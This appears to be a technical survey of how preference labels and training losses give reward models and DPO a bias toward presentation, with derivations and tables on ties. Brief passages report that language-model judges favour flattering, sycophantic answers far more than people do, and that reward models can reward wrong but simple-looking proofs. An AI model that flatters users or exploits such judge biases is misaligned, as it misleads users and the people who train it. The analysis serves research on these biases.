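Language models and reward models now do much of this judging, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether these models share people's tastes. Ordinary responses differ in many ways, so the researchers built pairs that differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite a response to add the feature, for example by turning prose into a list, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that general side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

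For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

- **Length:** Models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. This was one of the features on which the language-model judges departed furthest from people.
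- **Structure:** Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Most people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs.
- **Jargon:** Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, and chose the more technical version much more often.
- **Sycophancy:** Language-model judges chose the version that flattered or agreed with the user about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models chose it about as often as people did.
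- **Vagueness:** Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs here as well. Both kinds of model favoured answers with many broad claims over answers with a few specific ones more than people did.

Comparing how often a model and a group of people choose a feature is a better test of whether the model favours it too much than counting how often they disagree. If both choose the flattering version half the time, for unrelated reasons, they will disagree on half of the pairs even though they favour flattery equally. The language-model judges on sycophancy did differ from people in how often they chose it.

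The pairs also do not isolate style perfectly. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise recommends 30 minutes a day, and the shorter one leaves this out. Vague answers omit specific facts, which many developers would count as missing content. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may behave differently.

The researchers then looked for the same preferences in the data behind the four reward models, using 2,500 pairs from a collection called Skywork. The label favoured the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. If the figure for lists also held when both responses were correct, it would be 15.5 percentage points above an even split. But the researchers did not separate pairs by correctness, and responses with lists may also have been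 more accurate. Wang and colleagues also note that Skywork combines datasets labelled by people and by language models, so the labels do not purely reflect human taste.

### Random disagreement and style lean

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pairs like A and B, where both responses are correct but only one has headings. If annotators choose at random, the response with headings will usually win between 4,900 and 5,100 times. As the dataset grows, the share of wins for responses with headings gets closer to 50%, so the labels as a whole show no preference for either style.

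Now suppose that annotators choose the response with headings 65.5% of the time. In 10,000 comparisons, that response will win about 6,550. Collecting more pairs will make the estimate of this share more precise, but it won't remove the preference. Training on these labels will teach the reward model to give headings a higher reward.

Having more annotators label each pair won't remove a bias they share. If three people each choose the response with headings with probability 0.655, independently of one another, the majority chooses it 72.5% of the time. Voting makes each label reflect the annotators' taste more closely, including any taste for headings.

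HelpSteer3 averages the three closest votes on each pair and drops the pair if the result rounds to 0. Suppose the annotators see no difference and choose at random between the two "slightly better" options. With three votes, this rule drops the pair 75% of the time. With five votes, at least three always match, so the rule keeps the pair and gives it a label that looks unanimous. These random labels would favour the shorter response about half the time, so they would average out over many pairs. If the annotators follow the tie-break instead, every label favours the shorter response, and the preference does not average out.

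Disagreement averages out when it is unrelated to anything a reward model can detect in the prompt or the responses. A habit of favouring whichever response comes first is systematic, but it has no consistent effect on style if the order is random. Petrov and colleagues randomised the order and also included a term for this habit when calculating their ratings. Consistent preferences can also cancel out to give an even split. For example, annotators might prefer headings in instructions and plain prose in stories, and headings could still win exactly half the time overall. The reward model could learn both preferences because its input includes the prompt.

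The split also depends on who does the labelling. If half of the annotators always choose the response with headings and the other half never do, the labels divide evenly even though nobody is choosing at random. Hiring more people from one group would shift the labels toward that group's preference without anyone changing their mind.

Agreement rates can't show whether a dataset favors one style. Yang and colleagues point out that raters may agree because they respond to the same surface cues, which are only loosely related to quality. A more direct measure is how often raters prefer each style when both responses are correct, counted separately for different kinds of prompt.

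### When presentation is a real merit

A label based on presentation can be valid. An annotator who prefers the clearer of two correct answers is following the HelpSteer3 guidelines, and most users would probably make the same choice. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people usually preferred lists, so a reward model that favours lists partly reflects people's actual preferences. Removing every preference about presentation would also discard these valid ones.

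Presentation can affect correctness too. Petrov and colleagues found that when they strongly pushed models to be brief, the models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. The share of problems with a correct and complete solution fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and a milder instruction lowered it by 5.5 points. Proofs that rely on heavy computation are harder to read, but they are often more rigorous and less likely to leave out a small step. An annotator who prefers the longer of two correct proofs may have good reason to trust it more.

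These merits depend on the reader. The researchers think only one of their five benchmark measures has a direction that is always better, which is how reliably a model can use a technique on request. The two annotators in their study disagreed about which of two proofs for a problem about rooks was conceptually harder. One proof used more formal notation, and the other condensed the argument into an abstract count. Either verdict is reasonable, but a preference label records only the choice, not the kind of reader who made it.

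A preference that is sensible between two correct answers can also be harmful when an answer may be wrong. When the researchers repeated their comparisons without requiring correctness, the five most accurate models scored lower on 18 of 20 ratings for qualities such as conciseness and simplicity. Their correct solutions were now compared with wrong ones that were often very simple. One weaker model, Step-3.5-Flash, gained between 142 and 326 rating points, largely because its wrong solutions tended to offer high-level arguments that looked simple. Preferring the simpler of two correct proofs is reasonable, but a reward model that learned this preference without learning to check proofs would favour many of these wrong solutions.

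## How the training loss turns these labels into a reward for presentation

Both responses are correct, so if a labeller prefers B to A, the reward model can lower its loss only by rewarding something about B's presentation. The size of that reward depends on the other pairs in the dataset and on how long training runs. A reward with only two features is simple enough to solve, and it behaves quite differently early and late in training.

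### The update from a single pair

Let $c$ equal 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let $s$ equal 1 for a response with headings and 0 for one without, and ignore every other difference. The reward is

$$r = w_c\,c + w_s\,s,$$

where $w_c$ is the correctness weight and $w_s$ the style weight. Both start at 0. Write $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. The score gap is then $g = w_c\,\Delta c + w_s\,\Delta s$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. Its derivative with respect to $g$ is $-(1-\sigma(g))$, so the chain rule gives

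$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = -\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\Delta c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_s} = -\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\Delta s.$$

Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so a step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta(1-\sigma(g))\Delta c$ to the correctness weight and $\eta(1-\sigma(g))\Delta s$ to the style weight. The factor $1-\sigma(g)$, called the pair's pull here, is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label.

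| Preference | Kind of pair | $\Delta c$ | $\Delta s$ | First update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | Both-correct | 0 | +1 | Style weight rises by $\eta/2$ |
| A over B | Both-correct | 0 | −1 | Style weight falls by $\eta/2$ |
| B over C | Mixed | +1 | 0 | Correctness weight rises by $\eta/2$ |
| A over C | Mixed | +1 | −1 | Correctness weight rises and style weight falls, each by $\eta/2$ |

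When both responses are correct, $\Delta c$ is 0, so the whole update goes to style. At the start, every gap is 0 and every pull is one half, so a preference for B over A moves the reward as far as a preference for B over C. The same is true of DPO, because the policy starts identical to the reference model. A reward model with a newly added scoring layer starts with gaps close to 0, so its first pulls are close to one half.

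### A dataset in which headings win 70% of the time

Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, exactly one response has headings. In a share $q$ of the pairs, both responses are correct, and the one with headings wins 70% of the time, a style lean of 20 percentage points beyond an even split. The remaining pairs are mixed, and the correct response always wins. It has headings in half of these pairs, so style is unrelated to correctness.

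Averaged over the dataset, $\Delta c$ is $1-q$ and $\Delta s$ is $(0.7-0.3)q = 0.4q$. The first step moves each weight in proportion to these averages, so the style weight starts at $0.4q/(1-q)$ times the correctness weight. If a model is right 90% of the time on equally hard prompts, $q$ is about 82% after excluding pairs where both responses are wrong, and the style weight initially grows 1.8 times as fast as the correctness weight. For a while, the reward model would score C, which is wrong but has headings, above A. The correctness weight catches up when both weights are about 0.5.

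While the gaps are still fairly small, $\sigma(g)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac12 + g/4$. With this approximation, the average updates are zero when

$$(1-q)\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac{w_c}{4}\right)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2q-\tfrac{w_s}{4}=0.$$

The solution is $w_c = 2$ and $w_s = 0.8q$, so the ratio of the style weight to the correctness weight is $0.4q$. In this linearised regime, the ratio is proportional to the share of both-correct pairs, rising from 4% when $q$ is 10% to 36% when $q$ is 90%.

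The share affects the ratio here because the mixed pairs also provide evidence about headings. Headings appear equally often on the winning and losing sides of these pairs, which moves the style weight towards zero. If the two responses in every mixed pair had the same layout, as B and C do, this effect would disappear and the ratio would be 0.4 whatever the share. Matching the style within mixed pairs is a good way to isolate correctness, but it removes evidence that headings do not make an answer right.

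Training to convergence gives a different answer. Raising the correctness weight always lowers the loss on the mixed pairs, so no finite value is best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the general case: when a linear rule can classify all the data correctly, the size of the weights grows without limit and only their direction converges. As the correctness weight grows, the pull of the mixed pairs shrinks to almost nothing, and they stop holding the style weight down. Only the both-correct pairs still affect it, with an average update proportional to

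$$q\,\big[0.7\,(1-\sigma(w_s)) - 0.3\,\sigma(w_s)\big] = q\,\big[0.7-\sigma(w_s)\big].$$

This is zero when $\sigma(w_s)=0.7$, which gives $w_s=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. The share $q$ only multiplies the expression, so it doesn't affect the solution as long as it is above zero. A dataset with 10% both-correct pairs produces the same reward for headings as one with 90%.

The next table shows how the model reaches this result. Each entry is the style weight that minimises the loss when the correctness weight is fixed at the value on the left.

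| Correctness weight | $q$ = 10% | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* that this pattern holds for linear models in general. Any dataset splits into a part that some linear rule can classify perfectly and a remainder on which every linear rule makes mistakes. Under gradient descent, the weights for the first part grow logarithmically with the number of steps, while those for the remainder approach a finite optimum. In the example, the mixed pairs are the first part, and the both-correct pairs, with their 70–30 labels, are the remainder.

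This growth is very slow. With a constant step size, reaching a correctness weight of 6 takes about seven times as many steps as reaching 4. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) finds that the direction of the weights converges just as slowly, and suggests that this helps explain why further training can be useful even after a classifier makes no training errors.

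Both-correct pairs also account for a growing share of the remaining gradient. With half the pairs both-correct and a correctness weight of 4, the average pull is 0.02 for a mixed pair and 0.43 for a both-correct one. In the two-feature model, the updates from pairs where headings won cancel those from pairs where headings lost. But a real reward model can learn other features of presentation that predict which correct response won, and at this stage learning them would remove most of the loss that can still be reduced.

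At convergence the correctness weight is far larger than the style weight of 0.85, so the model ranks the correct response higher in every mixed pair. But the style weight has not shrunk, so when both responses are correct, the model still predicts that the one with headings will win 70% of the time.

This changes if the labels on both-correct pairs never disagree. HelpSteer3's annotators, for instance, are supposed to break every tie in favour of the shorter response. If "shorter" replaces "has headings" as the style feature and wins every both-correct pair, a linear rule can fit the entire dataset, and the style weight also grows without limit. Soudry and colleagues' result predicts the direction that maximises the smallest gap. The smallest gap is $w_s$ on a both-correct pair and $w_c - w_s$ on a mixed pair, so the best direction has $w_c = 2w_s$. Being short would be worth half as much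 as being right, again regardless of the share of both-correct pairs.

### Limited training, penalties and errors the model misses

Stopping early leaves the model in the upper rows of the table, where the share matters. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect because it stops the correctness weight from growing. So does limited capacity, if it prevents the model from always identifying the right response. The table below gives the solution for the same dataset in two cases. In the first, the loss includes a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights. In the second, there is no penalty, but the model's estimate of correctness picks the right response in only 80% of mixed pairs, with mistakes unrelated to style.

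| Share of both-correct pairs | With penalty: correctness weight | With penalty: style weight | 80% recognition: correctness weight | 80% recognition: style weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 0.76 | 1.6 | 0.79 |

With the penalty, the style weight rises from under a tenth of the correctness weight to more than two fifths as the share grows. A much stronger penalty keeps both weights near zero and brings the ratio of style to correctness close to its first-step value of $0.4q/(1-q)$, which is 3.6 when $q$ is 90%. Strong regularisation therefore shrinks both weights and leaves the larger weight on whichever feature has the larger average difference between chosen and rejected responses, even if that feature is style.

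If the reward model recognises the correct response in 80% of mixed pairs, the share matters even after unlimited training. The mixed pairs that the model gets wrong limit the correctness weight to about 1.5, and at that level the mixed pairs keep pulling the style weight down. The share therefore stops mattering only if the model recognises the correct response in essentially every mixed pair. That is plausible for arithmetic like the pencil problem but much less plausible for long proofs, so I expect the share to matter for most real reward models.

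### Mean bias and leakage

The example assumes that style is unrelated to correctness. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, drops this assumption and allows any number of features. It divides features into core and spurious, as does the team's later *Selective Tie Learning*.

They analyse DPO with a log-linear policy, meaning one in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. The loss is then the same logistic loss as above, with the gap multiplied by $\beta$. Training a linear reward model is the special case in which $\beta=1$ and the reference weights are zero. The analysis makes three main assumptions:

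- The policy is log-linear in a fixed set of features.
- Score gaps are small, so that the straight line can stand in for $\sigma$. The error in the predicted probability stays below 0.02 for gaps of up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps of up to 2.
- People's preferences do not change when spurious features change and core features stay the same.

Let $\mu$ be the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, and let $\Sigma$ be the average product of each feature difference with every other. Setting the linearised gradient to zero gives the equilibrium condition

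$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is how far the weights have moved from the reference policy. With one core feature and one spurious feature, the solution for the spurious weight is

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The two terms in the numerator are the two channels of Theorem 4.1. The first, mean bias, occurs when chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, so $\mu_s$ is not zero. The second, leakage, occurs when differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in quality, so $\Sigma_{cs}$ is not zero. If either quantity is nonzero, the spurious weight is also nonzero except for exceptional combinations of values. The 70% dataset has only mean bias, with $\mu_s = 0.4q$ and $\Sigma_{cs} = 0$, and the formula gives $0.8q$.

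If higher-quality responses tend to have more headings, $\Sigma_{cs}$ is positive and the leakage term is negative, so leakage alone would make the model penalise headings. In most datasets of this kind, however, $\mu_s$ will also be positive because better responses win, so the two terms will have opposite signs.

The terms in the numerator can cancel completely if labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and look only at quality. A response with a quality advantage of $d_c$ then wins with probability of about $\tfrac12 + a\,d_c/4$ for some constant $a$. This gives $\mu_c = \tfrac{a}{2}\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\mu_s=\tfrac{a}{2}\Sigma_{cs}$, so the numerator is exactly zero. The conclusion does not depend on the linear approximation. When a logistic model contains the rule that generated the labels, maximum likelihood with unlimited data recovers that rule, including its zero weight on style. We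 should therefore expect cancellation if labellers care only about quality and choose in the way that the loss assumes, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ then cannot vary independently. Moya and colleagues mention exact cancellation but set it aside as a special case that almost never occurs.

Their own simulations bear on this. They trained log-linear models on 10,000 comparisons with five core and five spurious features, for 15,000 steps and 30 random seeds, in three settings:

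- They drew the feature differences directly, with a nonzero mean and no model of the labeller. The gaps stayed below 1, and the spurious weights approached the predicted values.
- A simulated labeller used only the core features, with which the spurious ones correlated. The spurious weights overshot the prediction, drifted back down and were still above it when training stopped.
- A simulated labeller used both kinds of feature. The gaps were well outside the small-gap range and the linear formula gave weights that were too low, but a correction for the flattening of $\sigma$ brought the prediction back into line.

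In the second result, training seems to put a spurious weight on style early and then slowly remove it. This fits the cancellation argument, because the first gradient step depends only on $\mu$, and the correction through $\Sigma$ comes later. If training stopped early, the model would keep some of that weight even though no labeller cared about style.

The gaps stay small only if the features predict the winner weakly. A smaller $\beta$ does not make the small-gap assumption safer, because the equilibrium weights contain a factor of $1/\beta$, which cancels the $\beta$ in the gap. In the 70% dataset, correctness decides every mixed pair, so the linear solution has gaps of around 2, at the edge of the range in which the approximation is useful. This is why the linear solution's style weight of 0.40 for $q$ = 50% is lower than the 0.57 in the first table of weights.

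### When the model cannot see the mistake

Cancellation also occurs only if the model can represent everything that affects the labels. Reward models often miss errors, and a model that misses the error in a mixed pair scores the two responses as if both were correct.

Suppose labellers have no preference for headings, so both-correct pairs split evenly. Suppose also that careful solvers use headings more, so the correct response is the one with headings in 75% of the mixed pairs. The reward model fails to detect the mistake in one fifth of the mixed pairs, regardless of their style. In those pairs it cannot distinguish the responses by correctness, and the one with headings wins 75% of the time. If the dataset contains only mixed pairs, the style weight converges to $\ln(0.75/0.25)\approx 1.10$, which is larger than the 0.85 from labellers who do prefer headings.

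Adding both-correct pairs with evenly split labels reduces the style weight. If these pairs make up half of the dataset, headings win only about 54% of the pairs in which the model detects no difference in correctness, and the style weight falls to 0.17. The both-correct pairs help here because they give the model examples in which quality is equal and headings have no advantage.

So an unwanted reward for style can arise even when the labels are unbiased and no pair contains two correct answers. A reward model that is better at spotting errors would fix this version of the problem, but not the version in which labellers know both answers are correct and choose the one with headings.

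### Why more data from the same source does not help

Collecting more comparisons from the same labellers on the same kind of prompts does not change the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so it does not change the equilibrium. In the 70% example, the converged style weight centres on 0.85 with either 1,000 or 100,000 both-correct pairs, and only its standard error falls, from about 0.07 to about 0.007.

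Moya and colleagues apply this reasoning to performance after deployment in their Theorem 5.3. They measure how well the trained model predicts preferences in deployment and compare that with how well the best possible weights would do there. The shortfall has two parts, an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample of $n$ comparisons. Its main component shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The shift term is the shortfall that would remain with unlimited training data. It depends on the training and deployment distributions but not on $n$.

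The theorem needs a few further conditions, such as bounded features and weights and a limit on how different the two settings can be. These are needed mainly to control the estimation term. The conclusion about the shift term follows directly from splitting the shortfall into these two terms.

A nonzero style weight does not by itself mean that the shift term is large. If the average core differences stay the same, the change in the model's average log-likelihood between training and deployment is, to first order,

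$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{\text{deployment}}-\mu_s^{\text{training}}\big).$$

For a reward model trained on the example with $q$ = 50%, the linearised style weight is 0.4 and the average style difference is 0.2. If the new users share the labellers' taste, the difference stays at 0.2 and the average log-likelihood doesn't change. If they prefer plain text as strongly as the labellers preferred headings, the difference becomes −0.2 and the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.08. For comparison, random guessing gives a log-likelihood of −0.69.

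Moya and colleagues also consider the case where the correlation disappears. The spurious feature then contributes nothing on average, but it still adds noise to individual comparisons. In their coding example, the correct solutions in the training data tend to be verbose. Where correct solutions are concise as often as verbose, the model underrates the concise ones. Where the correlation reverses, as with verbose code from beginners that is mostly wrong, the model can prefer the wrong program.

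Data from a different source can help, because it changes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Moya and colleagues propose adding equal-value pairs with balanced labels.

### Do people's preferences really ignore style?

The third assumption is the hardest to reconcile with both-correct pairs. If correctness is the only core feature, the assumption implies that adding headings to A would not change how often people choose it, so each response in a both-correct pair would win half the time. But people usually prefer lists to plain prose, and some annotation guidelines tell labellers to reward clear formatting. A 70% win rate for headings contradicts the assumption.

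The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. It lists, as one source of spurious features, annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when the quality of the content is the same, which the assumption rules out. It also says it calls such features spurious because they should not determine what the policy does, not because they cannot influence annotators. That is the designer's judgement, whereas the assumption is a claim about annotators. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues again assume that preferences depend only on core features.

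The equilibrium condition holds even without the assumption, because it uses only the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. It therefore describes what a log-linear model learns whatever the labellers' reasons for choosing, as with the simulated labeller who used both kinds of feature. Without the assumption, however, the style weight is not necessarily a mistake about people's preferences. If labellers like headings, a weight of 0.85 accurately describes their taste.

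The shift term measures how badly the model predicts preferences at deployment. If labellers and users both choose headings 70% of the time, the style weight adds no loss by this measure. Even without a shift, though, the reward is wrong for a designer who regards A and B as equally valuable, while it works as intended for one who wants readable answers. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and on that view many developers collect these labels partly to learn them.

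### What the loss fixes and what the labels decide

When both responses in a pair are correct, the training loss updates the reward model only on how they differ in presentation. Neither choice of label can provide evidence about correctness, so this part of the model's tilt toward presentation comes from the structure of the loss.

The labels determine the sign and eventual size of the style weight. If headings win a fraction $h$ of the both-correct pairs, the weight in the two-feature model converges to $\ln\big(h/(1-h)\big)$, which is 0 at an even split, 0.20 at 55%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. The 65.5% win rate for lists in the Skywork data would give a weight of 0.64 if it also held between correct responses.

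When the labels on both-correct pairs are evenly split between styles, the pairs' average gradient with respect to the style weight is $\tfrac12\tanh(w_s/2)$, which always pushes the weight back towards zero. Moya and colleagues derive the same expression for pairs with balanced labels. These pairs therefore remove a reward for style that came from elsewhere. Both-correct pairs create such a reward when their labels consistently favour one style, so a large share of them is not in itself evidence of a problem.

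The split has to be close to even within each kind of prompt that the reward model can tell apart, not just across the whole dataset, because opposite preferences can cancel. If headings win 70% of the time on instructions and 30% on stories, the dataset can be evenly split overall, yet the model can learn a weight for headings of +0.85 on instructions and −0.85 on stories.

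## How ties are recorded, discarded or modelled

When an annotator sees no reason to prefer either response, the developer can force a choice, discard the pair, train the reward model towards an even split, or use a statistical model in which a tie is a third possible outcome. The same annotator opinions can produce quite different rewards for style depending on which option the developer chooses.

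### Forcing a choice

The binarized version of UltraFeedback contains two answers to a question about the professional activity of Ninette de Valois. Both correctly say ballet and add that she founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 scored both 8.5. One of them ends by stating 95% confidence. As *TODO* points out, the dataset still marks that answer as chosen, so DPO trains the policy towards it and away from the other.

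A label on a tied pair does little harm if the next one is equally likely to favour the other response. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analysed labellers who pick at random when they see a tie. Each response then wins whenever labellers prefer it, plus half of the times they see a tie. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices ranks the responses correctly but underestimates the gaps between them. If labellers see a tie half of the time when two responses are equally good, a true gap of 0 stays at 0, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77 and a gap of 4 to 3.51.

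Liu and colleagues treat this shrinkage as a serious bias. It matters less for pairs of correct answers, because random choices cannot create a style preference where none existed. Random choices also shrink small gaps proportionally more than large ones (23% and 12% in these examples), which slightly favours correctness if correctness accounts for the large gaps.

The assumption that labellers break ties at random is more doubtful, since guidelines like HelpSteer3's direct them to choose the shorter response. Suppose labellers prefer the shorter of two equally good responses 25% of the time, prefer the longer one 25% of the time and see a tie in the other 50%. If every tie goes to the shorter response, it wins 75% of the comparisons. The reward model learns a weight of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for being short, although the labellers' own preferences were evenly split.

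### Discarding the pair

Many developers drop pairs without a clear winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses and trained with DPO only on pairs whose chosen response was labelled "better" or "significantly better". Qwen2's developers got a similar result by sampling several responses and pairing the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest.

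Llama 3's rule filters pairs by strength of preference rather than by correctness. It probably removes many pairs of correct answers, but under guidelines like HelpSteer3's, it would keep such a pair if one answer was significantly clearer.

The legal dataset that Franzone and colleagues published in September 2026 uses a stricter rule, in which style is not a direct criterion. Four language models answered 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, using only retrieved passages. Each question came with six different sets of passages, three with the passage that supports the answer and three without it. A fifth model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each response separately.

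If the supporting passage is present, the rule compares two responses on four criteria in a fixed order, and the first difference decides the label:

1. **Answer behaviour:** attempting an answer beats declining to answer.
2. **Faithfulness:** an answer that the passages fully support beats one that they don't.
3. **Correctness:** an answer that agrees with the reference beats one that does not.
4. **Completeness:** an answer with the essential rule, conditions and exceptions beats one that omits some of them.

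If the supporting passage is missing, responses are compared only on answer behaviour, and declining to answer is preferred to attempting an answer. The researchers discard any pairs that remain tied. They left out conciseness as a criterion partly because it is often subjective in legal question answering.

| What decided the comparison | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer behaviour, supporting passage present | 610 |
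| Answer behaviour, supporting passage missing | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |
| Nothing (discarded) | 2,380 |

This dataset excludes pairs in which both answers are correct, faithful and complete, however much their wording differs. The drawback is that the rule discards about two thirds of the comparisons.

Style can still predict the labels that remain. When the supporting passage was present, winning answers averaged 94 tokens and losing refusals 11. When it was missing, winning refusals averaged 12 tokens and losing answers 104. The lengths were similar only when both responses attempted an answer, averaging 77 tokens for winners and 78 for losers. Training Ministral-8B on the original pairs raised its benchmark accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Accuracy reached 81.8% when Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar,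 although the test set also contained rewritten responses.

Which pairs the rule discards also depends on the judge. When three other models repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The remaining 7% or so presumably became ties, so a different judge would have discarded them.

### Training towards an even split

A developer can keep a tied pair by setting each response's target probability of winning to one half. As with evenly split labels, the derivative of the loss is $\tfrac12\tanh(g/2)$ for a score gap $g$, so training always moves the gap towards zero. Including the pair twice, once with each response as the winner, has the same effect on average. A later section covers using such balanced labels to remove a reward for style.

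For DPO, an even split also holds the policy near the reference model. If one response wins with probability $\gamma$, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing that response rather than the other by

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ this factor is 1, so the odds don't change. The factor rises quickly as $\gamma$ increases above 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a response wins 60% of the time, its odds relative to the other response become about 58 times what they were under the reference model.

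### Giving ties their own probability

Splitting a tie evenly between two responses treats a judgment that they are equally good as if half the annotators preferred each one. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) separated these cases by extending the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability.

Rao and Kupper started from how a judge perceives a difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the judge effectively sees the true gap plus some random noise and chooses whichever response seems better, however slight the difference. Rao and Kupper argued that people cannot detect very small differences. In their model, the judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie. With strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$, and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, the probabilities are

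$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+\nu p_j}, \qquad P(i\sim j)=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,p_i p_j}{(p_i+\nu p_j)(p_j+\nu p_i)}.$$

The first response wins with probability $\sigma(g-\alpha)$, where $g$ is the score gap. This is the Bradley–Terry curve shifted by the threshold $\alpha$. Setting $\nu=1$ removes the threshold and the ties.

Davidson instead began with a rule known as Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio of the two win probabilities should equal the ratio of the strengths. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. At a score gap of 1, the strengths have a ratio of 2.7, but with $\nu = 3$ the stronger response wins 4.4 times as often as the weaker one. Davidson kept the ratio intact and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

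$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j+2\kappa\sqrt{p_i p_j}}, \qquad P(i\sim j)=\frac{2\kappa\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i+p_j+2\kappa\sqrt{p_i p_j}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ controls how common ties are, and $\kappa=0$ gives back the Bradley–Terry model.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, by a team at Cambridge, puts these formulas into DPO to produce DPO-RK and DPO-D. The team assumed that equally good responses tie half of the time, which requires $\nu=3$ in the Rao–Kupper model and $\kappa=1$ in Davidson's. With equal strengths $p$, the Rao–Kupper model gives each response a win probability of $p/(p+3p)=\tfrac14$ and a tie probability of $8p^2/(4p)^2=\tfrac12$. Davidson's model gives the same probabilities, $p/(2p+2p)=\tfrac14$ and $2p/4p=\tfrac12$, but the two models give different probabilities when the responses' scores are unequal.

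| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 2 | 71.1% / 24.6% / 4.3% | 53.4% / 39.3% / 7.2% |
| 4 | 94.8% / 4.6% / 0.6% | 77.6% / 21.0% / 1.4% |

In Davidson's model, ties remain fairly common even when two scores differ by 4, so the scores must be further apart to predict a clear winner.

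### How a declared tie moves the scores

Both models consider a tie most likely when the gap is zero, so training on a declared tie moves the gap towards zero from either side. For a tied pair with gap $g$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\sigma(\alpha+g)-\sigma(\alpha-g)\ \text{ for Rao–Kupper,}\qquad \frac{\sinh(g/2)}{2\,\big(\cosh(g/2)+\kappa\big)}\ \text{ for Davidson.}$$

As $\kappa$ approaches 0, Davidson's expression becomes $\tfrac12\tanh(g/2)$, the same as for the even split. The next table compares the pull towards zero at $\nu=3$ and $\kappa=1$.

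| Score gap | Even split | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

*TODO* includes a Chatbot Arena comparison in which a user asked how high Mount Everest is. One model gave the height in a single sentence, and the other gave the same height in a paragraph about the mountain's location, name and climbers. The user saw no obvious difference in quality. If a reward model has learned to score long answers 2 points higher, training on this tie reduces that advantage under any of the three methods, and Rao–Kupper reduces it fastest.

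The threshold also changes the pull of a comparison in which the annotator picks a winner. At a gap of 0, a win has a pull of 0.5 in ordinary DPO and DPO-D, but 0.75 in DPO-RK, which gives that win only a 25% chance.

### Tests on translation and summarization

The Cambridge team tested the effect of adding tied pairs to the training data. For translation, they sampled 32 English versions of each Chinese or French sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 of each for French, so half of the training pairs were ties.

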